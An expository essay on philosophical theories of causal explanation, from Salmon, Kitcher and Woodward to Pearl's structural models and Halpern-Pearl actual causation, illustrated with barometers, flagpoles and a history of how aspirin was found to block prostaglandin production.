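Each story would produce every number in the table, and in each, low pressure screens off the barometer from storms. We use knowledge from outside the table to reject the second story. We know how barometers work, and that a small instrument in a hallway can't lower the pressure over a whole district.

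The statistics can rule out some causal explanations. Suppose that falling barometers and storms each lowered the pressure independently, with nothing else connecting them. Storms would then be no more common than usual on days when the barometer fell, so the chance of a storm on those days would be 0.20 instead of the 0.66 in the table. With more variables, though, the number of explanations that fit the statistics can grow quickly.

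The order of events can help to identify a cause. According to Papineau (1978), Salmon held that one event causes another if the two are statistically associated and no earlier factor screens off the association. Papineau doubted this approach and preferred the traditional view that causes determine their effects. Salmon's definition is also hard to apply in practice, because it covers every earlier factor and no one can be sure of having checked them all. If nobody had measured the air pressure, for example, a falling barometer would have seemed to cause the storm.

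In a review of Salmon's books, the statistician Cosma Shalizi identifies another gap. Salmon understood the difference between seeing the barometer fall and making it fall, but his notation doesn't distinguish the probability of a storm in the two cases. When the graduate students make the barometer fall as a joke, a storm doesn't become any more likely.

### Causal processes and marks

Salmon eventually gave up trying to define causes by statistics alone. In his causal-mechanical model, which he set out in a 1984 book, we explain an event by tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it, or those that make it up.

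He used marks to tell real causal processes from things that merely look like them. If you scuff a baseball in flight, it carries the scuff with it, so the moving ball is a causal process. If you distort the ball's shadow as it crosses one patch of grass, the shadow returns to its usual shape on the next patch unless you keep interfering. The shadow is a pseudo-process, because it can't carry a mark by itself. A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and both come away changed, as when two cars collide and dent each other.

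This seems to have been missing from the barometer case. One chain of processes leads from the air to the barometer and another from the air to the storm, so tracing both chains back brings us to the air pressure.

A process has many features, and most of them don't matter to the outcome. Christopher Hitchcock showed this in 1995 with an example from billiards. A cue strikes the cue ball and leaves some blue chalk on it. The cue ball then hits the eight ball, sets it moving, and passes on some of the chalk. The chalk is a mark that travels from cue to cue ball to eight ball, just as the momentum does. Only the momentum explains how the eight ball moves, but both pass the test of transmission.

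Salmon's own pill example has the same problem. When Jones swallows a pill, it dissolves, enters his blood and undergoes chemical changes. Each step is a genuine causal process, but none of this makes the pill relevant to his not being pregnant. A similar chain leads from the witch's wand to the salt it touches and then to the dissolved salt in the glass.

Salmon later replaced marks with conserved quantities, such as momentum and electric charge, which an isolated system can neither gain nor lose. This didn't solve the problem, because a billiard ball carries several of these quantities at once and the definition doesn't identify which one matters. In 1997 he conceded this and proposed that an explanation needs both a connecting process and statistical relevance.

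The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that rival causal stories may fit the same statistics and still differ in ways that Salmon's causal processes can't settle. That seems right as a criticism of a general theory, but checking for both dependence and a causal process is still good practical advice. It handles the examples above, since chalk makes no difference to how the eight ball moves and pills make no difference to whether a man becomes pregnant. For the same reason, a trial of aspirin should use a placebo made with the same filler as the aspirin tablet. The filler reaches the stomach by the same route as the drug, and only the comparison shows that it isn't what relieves the pain.

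Requiring a connecting process can rule out good explanations. Salmon says that sailors who knew how the tides follow the moon had no explanation of them until Newton supplied the causal connection. But in Newton's theory gravity acts across empty space, with no process in between, so on a strict reading of the causal-mechanical model Newton didn't explain the tides either. The aspirin explanation has a similar gap, because aspirin works by keeping the body from making prostaglandins, and prostaglandins that never existed can't carry a mark. We should keep the aspirin explanation and relax the requirement.

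Tracing a process in more detail can make an explanation worse. When a gas expands into a larger container, its final pressure depends on its temperature, its volume and the amount of gas. Nearly every arrangement of its molecules would have led to the same pressure, so a complete record of their paths would be full of facts that made no difference to the pressure.

### Kitcher's appeal to unification

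Philip Kitcher tried to account for relevance and direction without starting from causes. *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* develops Friedman's idea that science explains by unifying. Kitcher argues that the best way to organise our beliefs is to derive as many of them as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. An argument pattern is a template with blanks and instructions for filling them. One such template contains the line "Organisms with two copies of A develop P", where A stands for a form of a gene and P for a trait. The more tightly a pattern restricts the arguments that fit it, the better. A derivation explains its conclusion only if it belongs to the best overall set, which Kitcher calls the explanatory store. He thinks our judgements about causes come from this search for unity.

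Kitcher can easily reject the explanation that salt dissolves because it was hexed. Chemists derive the dissolving of salt from its molecular structure, with or without a spell. If we replace their pattern of derivation with one about spells, we can no longer derive the dissolving of unhexed salt. If we keep both, we have an extra pattern and no new conclusions. Kitcher also considers the claim that salt dissolves because it is "hexable", meaning that someone could cast a spell on it. This covers all salt, but everything else is hexable too, so the word adds nothing and we can delete it.

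He treats the flagpole in the same way. We normally explain a thing's size by how it came to be that size and what has happened to it since. This pattern works for flagpoles, mountains, stars and animals. It also covers van Fraassen's tower, whose owner chose its height for the shadow it would cast, because the owner's plan is part of how the tower came to be. Adding a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows gives us no new conclusions, and using only the shadow pattern would lose some, because an object in the dark has no shadow.

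Kitcher himself raises an obvious reply. An unlit flagpole is still disposed to cast a shadow of a certain length if someone shines a light on it, so perhaps we could derive the sizes of all objects from such dispositions. Kitcher answers that the dispositions would have very little in common. A thin sheet of glass would cast a shadow only if someone first coated it with something opaque, and the gut of an embryo only if someone unrolled it. A DNA molecule would need a special coating and radiation. "Disposed to cast a shadow" would become one name for a long list of unrelated properties, and Kitcher doesn't allow a pattern to use such artificial predicates.

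This answer depends on which predicates our language treats as natural. Kitcher admits that scientists sometimes have good reason to change their language, so he needs further rules to stop them from adopting the artificial predicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a more basic objection to Kitcher's first argument, which relies on the fact that some objects don't cast enough shadows to reveal all their dimensions. Even if every object did, shadows still wouldn't explain heights.

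Eric Barnes gave an example in 1992 in which the backward pattern unifies as well as the forward one, because both use the same laws and the same kinds of fact. With Newton's laws we can derive where the planets will be next year from where they are now and how they are moving, and we can derive where they are now from the same facts about next year. We ordinarily think that only the first derivation explains. Kitcher can't reply that fundamental physics has no preferred direction of explanation, because he set out to recover our ordinary judgements about cause and effect.

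Kitcher also has to say that only the most unified account explains anything. Otherwise the spell would count as a poor explanation of why hexed salt dissolves, when it is no explanation. But Galileo's law of falling bodies does explain why a stone falls as it does, even though Newton's theory unifies far more. Unification is a good reason to prefer one explanation to another, but it isn't a reliable test of the direction of explanation.

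### Questions for a judge

A premise can be dropped from an explanation if removing the suspect factor from both the general claims and the particular facts leaves the outcome just as likely. For example, an advertisement might attribute a tablet's effect to its aspirin and to its being made in a Swiss laboratory. If the same dose from another laboratory gives the same relief, the Swiss laboratory can be left out of the explanation.

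An argument can often be reversed and still be valid, as the flagpole argument can. This is not a fault in the original, but it means we can't use validity to decide which direction is explanatory. We have to ask which fact could have been there without the other. Anna could have taken an aspirin and had no relief, or had relief without taking one, so the clue from Bromberger's pendulum doesn't help here. We can decide from the order of events instead, because she took the tablet before the relief came.

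A third factor, the timing of the headache, could explain both why people take aspirin and why they feel better. They tend to take it when the headache is at its worst, which is also when it will often ease whatever they do.

The same question applies to the aspirin explanation. Suppose that an injury produced prostaglandins and pain by two separate routes. Prostaglandins and pain would then rise and fall together without either causing the other, like the barometer reading and the storm. If a doctor could measure the injury exactly, she could check whether it screens off the prostaglandins from the pain. But any real measure of injury is rough, and a rough measure can leave a misleading correlation, as the word "low" did for the pressure. A better test is to lower the prostaglandins without changing the injury and see whether the pain eases.

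## Checking what an intervention would change

Lowering a patient's prostaglandins without affecting her injury would be an intervention. James Woodward based a theory of explanation on such changes in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. On his account, an explanation must let us work out how the outcome would have differed if the facts it cites had been different.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such an explanation needs a generalisation E = f(C) that stays true under at least some interventions on C, together with the actual value of C. We can then derive the value E actually had, as Hempel required, and the values it would have had if C had been different. By this test, John Jones's birth-control pills don't explain why he avoided pregnancy, because he would still have avoided it if he had stopped taking them. The length of a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the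 pole's height either, because the shadow gets longer as the sun sinks while the height stays the same, whereas a taller pole would cast a longer shadow.

Woodward's account also allows for causes that work by preventing something, which Salmon's account of causal processes did not. If the body had made the prostaglandins that aspirin blocked, the pain would have been worse. Likewise, a gardener's failure to water a plant can explain its death. The failure of every passing stranger who might have watered it can explain the death too, so we have to use context to decide which failure is worth mentioning.

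### What counts as an intervention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives Woodward's four conditions on an intervention. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether aspirin affects pain, and tosses a coin to decide whether each patient takes it.

1. The intervention alone must determine the value of the cause. Patients must follow the coin, and not take aspirin because their headaches feel bad.
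2. It must not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the cause. Patients who know that they have taken aspirin may feel better because they expect to, so the others need a placebo.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention may affect the outcome by another route. A doctor who picked the patients with mild headaches for aspirin would break this condition, and a coin doesn't.
4. It must leave the other causes of the outcome unchanged, apart from those that the aspirin itself changes. The aspirin patients must not also get quieter rooms.

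Peter Menzies and Huw Price had proposed a simpler account in 1993, in which one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. But an experimenter could freely choose to push the barometer's needle down whenever she saw the air pressure fall. Storms would still follow the needle's fall, even though it doesn't cause them. Her choice is free, but it breaks the third condition. An intervention doesn't need a human agent either. Nobody can move the moon, but its gravity causes the tides because they would be different if something did move it.

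One objection is that these conditions can't tell us what causation is, because they use the word "cause". Woodward accepts that he hasn't reduced causation to anything simpler. He replies that to find out whether aspirin affects pain, we need to know how the coin affects the patients, but we don't need to know the answer already. That is enough for someone checking an explanation, though it won't satisfy a philosopher who wants a definition of causation in non-causal terms.

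### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations for how they depend on one another. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and each of the others gets its value from its own equation. To represent an intervention on a variable, we replace its equation with the value we want and leave every other equation alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x).

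The notation separates seeing from doing, which Salmon's probabilities could not. The three causal stories that fitted the invented weather record disagree about what would happen if someone forced the barometer down or forced the pressure low:

| Causal story | Chance of a storm after forcing the barometer down | Chance of a storm after forcing the pressure low |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure causes both the fall and the storm | 0.20 | 0.80 |
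| The fall lowers the pressure, which brings the storm | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| The storm lowers the pressure, which makes the barometer fall | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Recording these three variables for another thousand days wouldn't tell us which story is true, but the two interventions would.

### A model of aspirin

The following model of aspirin is also invented. A is 1 if a patient takes aspirin and 0 if she doesn't. P is the prostaglandin level in the painful tissue, as a percentage of its level without aspirin. Pain runs from 0 to 10.

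P = 100 − 80A

pain = 2 + 0.06P − A

Without aspirin, P is 100 and pain is 2 + 6 = 8. With aspirin, P is 20 and pain is 2 + 1.2 − 1 = 2.2. Aspirin therefore takes away 5.8 points of pain. To see how much of this relief runs through prostaglandins, we delete the first equation and set P ourselves:

| | P at 100 | P at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No aspirin | 8 | 3.2 |
| Aspirin | 7 | 2.2 |

With P held at 100, aspirin lowers pain only from 8 to 7, so 1 point of relief doesn't depend on lowering P. The remaining 4.8 points come from reducing prostaglandins, which makes P a mediator. Lowering P to 20 without aspirin confirms this figure, since pain falls from 8 to 3.2. In this model, "aspirin relieves pain because it blocks prostaglandins" accounts for about five-sixths of the relief.

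A bare trial of aspirin gives us only the 8 and the 2.2. Those results fit a rival equation equally well:

pain = 8 − 5.8A

In the rival model, aspirin still lowers prostaglandins, but prostaglandins don't affect pain. Measuring P in both groups wouldn't distinguish the models, since in both P is 100 without aspirin and 20 with it. Their predictions differ only for interventions on P. If we gave a patient aspirin and restored her prostaglandins to 100, her pain would be 7 on the first model and 2.2 on the rival. We therefore need to change prostaglandins directly before we can add "because it blocks prostaglandins" to "aspirin relieves pain".

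Researchers often skip this step and instead look for a correlation between the mediator and the outcome within a trial. Suppose the aspirin patients with the lowest prostaglandin levels also had the least pain. They may have had milder injuries, which kept both their prostaglandins and their pain low. The trial randomised who took aspirin, but not how far each patient's prostaglandins fell. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* makes this point about mediation studies in general. Pearl (2013) explains in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that an experiment can measure a treatment's effect at a fixed level of the mediator if it randomises both. For aspirin, one coin toss would assign the drug and another the prostaglandin level, giving the four groups in the table.

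Published studies often fall well short of this. According to *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, one review found that more than half of the mediation studies it covered had measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time, so their data couldn't show which changed first.

Subtracting 1 from 5.8 gave the right answer only because the model is linear. Suppose instead that aspirin's other route works only when P is below 50. Aspirin would then have no effect with P held at 100, so subtracting would attribute all 5.8 points to prostaglandins. But lowering P to 20 without aspirin removes only 4.8 points. The remaining 1 point requires both aspirin and low prostaglandins.

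Pearl therefore defines the indirect effect without subtraction. We withhold the treatment and give each patient the level of the mediator she would have had with it. The resulting effect is easy to compute in a model but hard to measure in people, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the treatment on the same occasion. Estimating it for a real population takes further assumptions.

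Two routes can also work against each other. In an example Pearl takes from Germund Hesslow, a birth-control pill may cause blood clots directly, but it also prevents pregnancy, which makes clots more likely. If the two effects were equally large, they would cancel out, and a trial would find no total effect on clots even though the pill was acting through both routes.

### When a backup cause hides the dependence

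Sometimes an outcome doesn't depend on its cause because something else would have produced it anyway. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so the bottle's breaking didn't depend on her throw, even though her throw plainly caused it. Philosophers call this pre-emption. The same would be true of Anna's aspirin if her husband had been about to give her one when she took it.

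Joseph Halpern and Pearl's answer is to include in the model what happened between the throws and the shattering. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, set out the equations. Every variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

- ST and BT: Suzy throws, and Billy throws.
- SH = 1 if ST = 1. Suzy's rock hits the bottle if she throws.
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0. Billy's rock hits the intact bottle if he throws and hers doesn't get there first.
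- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1. The bottle shatters if either rock hits it.

A simpler model without SH and BH would treat the two children alike. As *Causes and Explanations* points out, that model couldn't distinguish Suzy's rock arriving first from both rocks arriving together.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives three conditions for one event to be an actual cause of another. Both events must have happened. There must be some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that changing the first event while holding those variables at their actual values would have prevented the second. And the cause must contain nothing unnecessary, so if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" does not count as a cause of it.

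Billy's rock never hit the intact bottle, so we may hold BH fixed at 0. If Suzy then doesn't throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw fails this test because it would make a difference only if Suzy's rock had missed, and her rock actually hit (SH = 1).

Earlier versions of the definition also allowed variables to be frozen at values they never had. Halpern describes a prisoner who dies because C loads a gun and shoots him. A has loaded a gun for B, but B doesn't fire. The original definition made A's loading a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C hadn't. Freezing variables only at their actual values removes this result.

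Halpern and Pass point out that the freezing used for Suzy and Billy also isolates an effect along a single path. We did something similar when we held prostaglandins fixed to find aspirin's other route.

The definition has its own difficulties. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to start a forest fire. Under Halpern's definition, the two together are a cause and each is only part of a cause. If we add variables for whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, each becomes a cause by itself. Halpern welcomes this, because adding the variables shows that we care how the fire started. He also discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin who adds poison only because the antidote is there. Under the definition, the antidote is a cause of the man's survival, which seems wrong, and Halpern thinks a good answer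 has to consider what normally happens.

What we call a cause depends partly on which variables we choose, but the dependence between those variables isn't up to us. Each equation is right or wrong about what would happen under each change, and people who disagree about the word "cause" can still agree on all the equations.

A more precise question sometimes avoids the problem. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, notes that Suzy's throw explains why the glass broke at that moment rather than slightly later. It doesn't explain why the glass broke rather than staying whole, since keeping it whole would have required stopping both children. The distinction matters whenever a second reason would have been enough to produce the same outcome, as when a lender's program would have refused an applicant anyway.

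### Causes described too narrowly or too broadly

An explanation can pick out the right cause but describe it too narrowly or too broadly. In Stephen Yablo's 1992 example, trainers teach a pigeon called Sophie to peck only at red things, then show her a scarlet target, which she pecks. "Because it was scarlet" is too narrow, since it suggests that she would have ignored a crimson target. "Because it was coloured" is too broad, since it suggests that she would have pecked at a blue one. "Because it was red" fits what she would do in every case. Philosophers call this fit between cause and effect proportionality.

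A single intervention won't show whether an explanation is too narrow or too broad. If we replace the scarlet target with a green one, Sophie stops pecking, so "scarlet" passes. If we replace it with a transparent one, she also stops, so "coloured" passes. We also have to try crimson, to check whether "scarlet" is too narrow, and blue, to check whether "coloured" is too broad. Likewise, if we explain a patient's relief by saying "because she took exactly 1,000 mg of aspirin", that is too narrow if 990 mg would have worked as well, and "because she took a tablet" is too broad if a sugar pill would have failed.

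According to *Proportionality (2021)*, Yablo held that the claim about scarlet is false, not just worse than the claim about red. That seems too strong. McDonnell observes that in a laboratory with only scarlet and transparent targets, none of the three explanations would mislead anyone. Sophie pecks because the target is scarlet rather than transparent, not because it is scarlet rather than crimson. The alternatives we have in mind affect which description is best, but not how Sophie responds to each colour.

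Philosophers also disagree about how much detail an explanation should include. Elliott Sober argued in 1999 that the particular carcinogens in smoke explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does. But any one carcinogen accounts for only some of the cases, while smoking makes a difference to most of them. Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake object that Woodward's standard favours the finest detail, because a full physical description of the target would answer every question that "red" answers and many more. This objection has some force against the theory. But if we only want to know whether Sophie pecks, the exact shade of a red target doesn't change the answer.

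### How stable the dependence is

The stability of a dependence is the range of changes over which it continues to hold. Some of these are changes to the cause itself. The force of a spring grows in proportion to how far we stretch it, but only until it breaks. In the aspirin model, A can be only 0 or 1. If we entered 2 for a double dose, P would be −60, which is impossible. Other changes are to the background. Smoking causes lung cancer in people with very different diets and surroundings, so that dependence is also stable under background changes.

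Hempel required an explanation to include a law, but Woodward requires only a generalisation that holds under some interventions. The generalisation that a painful tissue hurts less when it makes fewer prostaglandins can therefore explain a patient's relief, even though it has exceptions. An unstable dependence can explain a case in which it held, but it doesn't reliably predict the next case.

Woodward and Hitchcock also use this idea to compare explanations. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling stone near the ground. With Newton's theory, we can also work out how fast the stone would fall if the earth were heavier or the stone much farther away, so the theory gives a deeper explanation. Covering more cases doesn't by itself make an explanation deeper. If we join Galileo's law to Boyle's law, the result applies to stones as well as gases, but we learn nothing new about what the pressure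 of a gas depends on. This is a good reason to distrust an explanation whose main merit is that it applies to everything.

### Explanations that don't seem causal

Some explanations seem to work without citing causes. Königsberg had seven bridges connecting four areas of land, and Leonhard Euler proved in 1736 that no walk could cross every bridge exactly once. A walker who passes through an area uses one bridge to enter and another to leave, so any area where she neither starts nor finishes must have an even number of bridges. So at most two areas can have an odd number, but in Königsberg all four did. Marc Lange gives a simpler example. Nobody can divide 23 whole strawberries evenly among three children, because 23 isn't divisible by three.

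These look like good explanations, and neither describes how walkers or strawberries move. If they are good, not every explanation has to identify a cause.

One reply is that explanation requires objective dependence, but the dependence need not be causal. With 24 strawberries, each child could have had eight. With one more bridge between any two of Königsberg's areas, only two areas would have had an odd number of bridges, and the walk would have been possible. In both cases, different facts would have changed the outcome, whatever anyone thought about it. Woodward himself took this view in 2018. He counts an explanation as non-causal if the link between the facts and the outcome is mathematical, as with the bridges, or if no intervention on the facts is possible, as with the claim that planets can have stable orbits because space has three dimensions and not more. Ross, in *Explanation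 in Biology*, reports growing agreement that mathematical explanations are legitimate, and says that explanation needs a dependency relation, which can be of different kinds.

This reply has difficulty accounting for the direction of explanation. We can deduce from the possibility of such a walk that no more than two areas have an odd number of bridges, much as we can deduce the flagpole's height from its shadow. Interventions still establish the direction for the bridges, because a builder can make the walk possible only by changing the layout, for example by adding a bridge. Nobody can change the number of dimensions of space, so defenders of non-causal explanation need some other account of direction in that case.

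Michael Strevens, by contrast, holds that all these explanations are causal and that mathematics only helps us describe the causes. The layout of the bridges constrains every walker, whichever route she tries, and Euler's proof identifies the feature of the layout that does so. This is plausible for Königsberg but less so for the strawberries. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, the impossibility there doesn't seem to come from any structure that influences how people share them out. The first reply handles that case better.

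The aspirin explanation still needs the intervention check. The mathematical examples mostly explain why something is possible or impossible, but Anna's headache could have gone or stayed. Someone who says it went because aspirin blocked her prostaglandins is claiming that one change in her body caused another.

### What to ask for

An explanation can be checked this way when its defender can name a variable, a change to it, and the difference the change should make. In the aspirin model, the variable is the prostaglandin level in the painful tissue. If that level is raised from 20 back to 100 in a patient who has taken aspirin, her pain should rise from 2.2 to 7.

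An explanation can lack any of these parts. "Aspirin restores the body's balance" doesn't name a variable that anyone could set. "Prostaglandins are involved in pain" names one but doesn't specify a change, so it would fit almost any result. "Restoring the prostaglandins will bring back some pain" doesn't give the size of the difference, which matters because prostaglandins are supposed to account for most of the relief. If her pain rose only to 3, they would account for 0.8 of the 5.8 points, and something else would have to account for the other 5.

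If the intervention makes no difference, the explanation is probably wrong, but we should still check for a backup cause or a second route that cancels the first. Anyone defending the explanation should say which one they suspect and what we could hold fixed to reveal it. Otherwise they could save any explanation by saying that something must have hidden the effect.

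## How the aspirin explanation was established

Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, made aspirin in pure form in 1897 by attaching an acetyl group, a small cluster of atoms, to salicylic acid, an older remedy that often upset the stomach. Bayer registered the name "Aspirin" in Berlin on 1 February 1899 and began selling the tablets a few weeks later. According to Schrör (2009), in *Acetylsalicylic Acid*, Bayer's head of pharmacology thought of aspirin as a gentler way to get salicylic acid into the body. By 1924 a Cologne newspaper was advising readers with flu to take three tablets a day, though nobody yet knew how they worked.

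By the 1960s pharmacologists knew which pains aspirin relieves. Vane and Botting (2003), in *The mechanism of action of aspirin*, report that aspirin and similar drugs help with mild or moderate pain, such as that of arthritis, but not with severe pain. In mice, the drugs prevent the stretching movements that begin some time after an injection of dilute acid into the belly, but they do not relieve the immediate pain of a pinched tail. Experiments published in 1964 showed that aspirin relieves pain by acting in tissues outside the brain and spinal cord.

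Aspirin interferes with many chemical reactions in the body, and researchers proposed several of these interactions as explanations for its effects. Some suggested that it disrupts the way cells capture energy from food, and others that it blocks enzymes cells need to build proteins. Vane and Botting give three reasons why these theories failed. Interfering with most of the reactions required more aspirin than a patient's blood contains. The drugs that interfered with them most were not the ones that best reduced inflammation. And nobody could convincingly explain why interfering with them should relieve pain, fever and inflammation.

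### The three papers of 1971

The pharmacologist John Vane came to the question while studying allergic reactions. He and Priscilla Piper pumped salt solution through lungs taken from guinea pigs they had made allergic. They set off an allergic reaction and ran the fluid from the lungs over strips of tissue that contract in response to particular substances. The strips responded to prostaglandins and to an unknown substance that lost half its strength in about two minutes. Aspirin stopped the lungs from releasing the unknown substance and reduced their output of prostaglandins. In 1975 other researchers identified the substance as thromboxane A₂, a close chemical relative of the prostaglandins.

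Vane later realised that the tissues in such experiments released far more prostaglandin than they had contained at the start. They had to be making it during the experiments, so aspirin might be blocking its production. The Rheumatologist quotes his recollection of announcing "I think I know how aspirin works" on a Monday morning, after the idea came to him over the weekend.

He tested the idea that day. He ground up guinea-pig lungs, removed the debris and divided the remaining liquid, which contained the enzyme, among test tubes. He added arachidonic acid, the fatty acid from which the body makes prostaglandins, to every tube and a drug to some of them. After 30 minutes at 37°C, he measured the prostaglandin. Aspirin, sodium salicylate and indomethacin, a much stronger anti-inflammatory drug, all reduced it, and larger amounts reduced it more. Indomethacin halved production at about 0.3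 micrograms per millilitre, aspirin at about 6 and salicylate at about 100.

Morphine, hydrocortisone and an antihistamine had little or no effect on the enzyme. These comparisons matter because almost any drug might have damaged an enzyme in a test tube. Morphine relieves pain and hydrocortisone reduces inflammation, but neither has the same overall effects as aspirin.

In the second paper, Bryan Smith and Al Willis tested aspirin in people rather than in ground-up guinea-pig lung. They took blood from three colleagues before they swallowed 600 mg of aspirin and again an hour later. They separated out the platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, and activated them with thrombin. After aspirin, the platelets released much less prostaglandin, while the other substances that Smith and Willis measured showed no consistent change. Three people is a tiny sample, and there was no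 placebo group. The missing placebo matters less than it would in a study of pain, because a person's expectations are unlikely to change how washed platelets behave in a test tube.

In the third paper, Sérgio Ferreira, Salvador Moncada and Vane pumped fluid through a spleen removed from a dog. Aspirin and indomethacin stopped the spleen from releasing prostaglandins, so the effect also occurred in an intact organ.

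The new theory did well where the old ones had failed. In 1972 Roderick Flower and colleagues found that the drugs blocked the enzyme at concentrations found in patients' blood, even after allowing for the part of each drug that sticks to blood proteins. Blocking the enzyme could also plausibly help, because other researchers had already found prostaglandins in inflamed tissue and had produced fever and inflammation by injecting them. The drugs' strength against the enzyme only partly matched their strength in patients. Indomethacin was the strongest in both, but salicylate seemed too weak against the enzyme.

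None of the three papers measured pain. They supported the invented model's equation for how aspirin lowers prostaglandins, but did not test its equation for how prostaglandins affect pain.

### What aspirin does to the enzyme

An injured or stimulated cell releases arachidonic acid from its membrane. Cyclooxygenase adds oxygen to the acid, and other enzymes convert the result into different final products. *Aspirin* (Paez Espinosa, Murad and Khasawneh, 2011) traces this pathway in platelets, where the product is thromboxane A₂, which activates more platelets. In inflamed tissue, the main product is prostaglandin E₂.

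Aspirin could interfere at any of these steps. Vane's experiment had already ruled out the possibility that it works only by stopping cells from freeing arachidonic acid, because he had added the acid to the test tubes himself.

Gerald Roth and Philip Majerus found out where aspirin acts. *The mechanism of the effect of aspirin on human platelets* (Roth and Majerus, 1975) started from the fact that aspirin can pass its acetyl group to proteins. Majerus's team made aspirin with radioactive hydrogen in the acetyl group, so that any protein that received it would become radioactive. According to *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* (Rocca and Petrucci, 2012), one platelet protein took up this label within minutes, at aspirin concentrations of up to 30 micromolar. That is about 5 micrograms per millilitre, close to the concentration that halved production in Vane's test tubes.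 Albumin and other blood proteins took up the label only at higher concentrations.

The group then compared the labelling with the loss of enzyme activity, using tissue from sheep and cattle. After 15 minutes at 100 micromolar, aspirin had produced half of the maximum labelling and halved the enzyme's activity. Arachidonic acid protected the protein from the label, which suggests that it competes with aspirin for the same site on the protein.

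Later work showed that the acetyl group attaches to a serine, one of the enzyme's amino acids, at position 530 in the chain (some researchers number it 529). There it blocks the channel through which arachidonic acid reaches the part of the enzyme that acts on it. David DeWitt, William Smith and colleagues tested this in 1990 by replacing the serine with alanine, an amino acid that can't accept the acetyl group. The altered enzyme still worked, but aspirin no longer stopped it. This is much better evidence than the match between labelling and inhibition, because the researchers changed the suspected site without disabling the enzyme.

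The acetyl group stays on permanently, so a cell can replace the lost activity only by making new enzyme. The protein also carries out the next reaction in the pathway, which aspirin does not block.

In 1991 Daniel Simmons and colleagues reported a second gene for cyclooxygenase. Most tissues contain the first form, COX-1, all the time, and it makes prostaglandins that protect the stomach lining. Cells make large amounts of the second form, COX-2, when they are inflamed. Aspirin attaches to the matching serine in COX-2, at position 516, but the channel in COX-2 is slightly wider than in COX-1. Some arachidonic acid still gets past, and the enzyme turns it into a different compound. Aspirin therefore changes what COX-2 makes as well as how much prostaglandin it makes. Vane's 1971 explanation still held, but it now involved two enzymes that respond to aspirin differently.

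### From prostaglandins to pain

To find out whether prostaglandins affect pain, researchers had to change their levels without using aspirin. The simplest way was to add more. In 1972 Ferreira infused small amounts of prostaglandin under the skin of volunteers. The prostaglandin caused no pain by itself but made the area tender, and the area became painful when he added bradykinin or histamine, which injured tissue also releases. This tested the link from prostaglandins to sensitive nerves without relying on any drug that might have other effects.

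Prostaglandins make a nerve ending more sensitive by binding to its receptors. The binding starts a series of reactions inside the nerve that let its ion channels open more easily, so a weaker stimulus makes it fire. This helps to explain why, as pharmacologists had noticed before 1971, aspirin did little against the pain of a pinch but reduced the stretching movements of mice given acid in the belly. A pinch hurts before the tissue has had time to make much prostaglandin, so aspirin has little to prevent. The stretching movements begin later, once the acid has inflamed the belly.

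Headaches needed a separate test because skin differs from the tissues around the brain. In 2012 researchers in Copenhagen infused prostaglandin E₂ into the blood of 12 migraine patients. Most had a migraine-like attack, and none did after a placebo.

Adding prostaglandin shows that it can produce or increase pain, but not that the body's own prostaglandins do so after an injury. Many irritants would hurt at a large enough dose, including ones the body never makes. A better test is to stop prostaglandins from acting in an animal that can still make them. In 1997 Takahiko Murata and colleagues bred mice without the receptor for prostacyclin, another prostaglandin. After an injection of acid, these mice showed about as little pain as normal mice treated with indomethacin.

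However, the mice had lacked the receptor since before birth, so their bodies may have developed differently, which could have affected the result. A mouse with acid in its belly also differs from a person with a headache. The argument is stronger because the injections and the missing receptors have different weaknesses. An injection may supply an unnatural amount of prostaglandin, which is not a concern in mice that lack the receptor but make their own prostaglandins. Deleting the receptor may alter an animal's development, and injections avoid that problem.

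The evidence still comes from several species and tissues. Using it to explain Anna's relief means assuming that aspirin lowers prostaglandins in the tissue where her pain starts, and by enough to reduce the pain. The experiment that the mediation model requires isn't practical for headaches, because nobody can set the prostaglandin level in a patient's head at will. We therefore have good reason to believe that much of aspirin's effect on pain comes from lowering prostaglandins, but we have no measured figure to replace the invented five-sixths.

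### The salicylate anomaly

Doctors began using salicylate successfully against rheumatism in the 1870s, and in patients with arthritis it reduces inflammation about as well as aspirin does. But if aspirin reduces inflammation by acetylating cyclooxygenase, salicylate should hardly work, because it has no acetyl group to transfer. In Vane's test-tube experiments, it was only about a fifteenth as strong as aspirin.

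The anomaly also affects the explanation of aspirin itself, because the body turns aspirin into salicylate. *Beyond COX-1* (Ornelas, Zacharias-Millward and colleagues, 2017) reports that aspirin has a half-life of 13 to 19 minutes in the blood, while salicylate has one of about two hours. An arthritis patient who takes aspirin regularly therefore has far more salicylate than aspirin in her blood for most of the day.

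One possible answer is that patients took a lot of salicylate. Schrör reports doses of 4 to 6 grams a day for chronic rheumatic pain, which can raise the concentration in the blood above the 100 micrograms per millilitre that halved production in Vane's test. But much of that salicylate is bound to blood proteins and can't act on an enzyme, so the dose probably isn't a complete answer.

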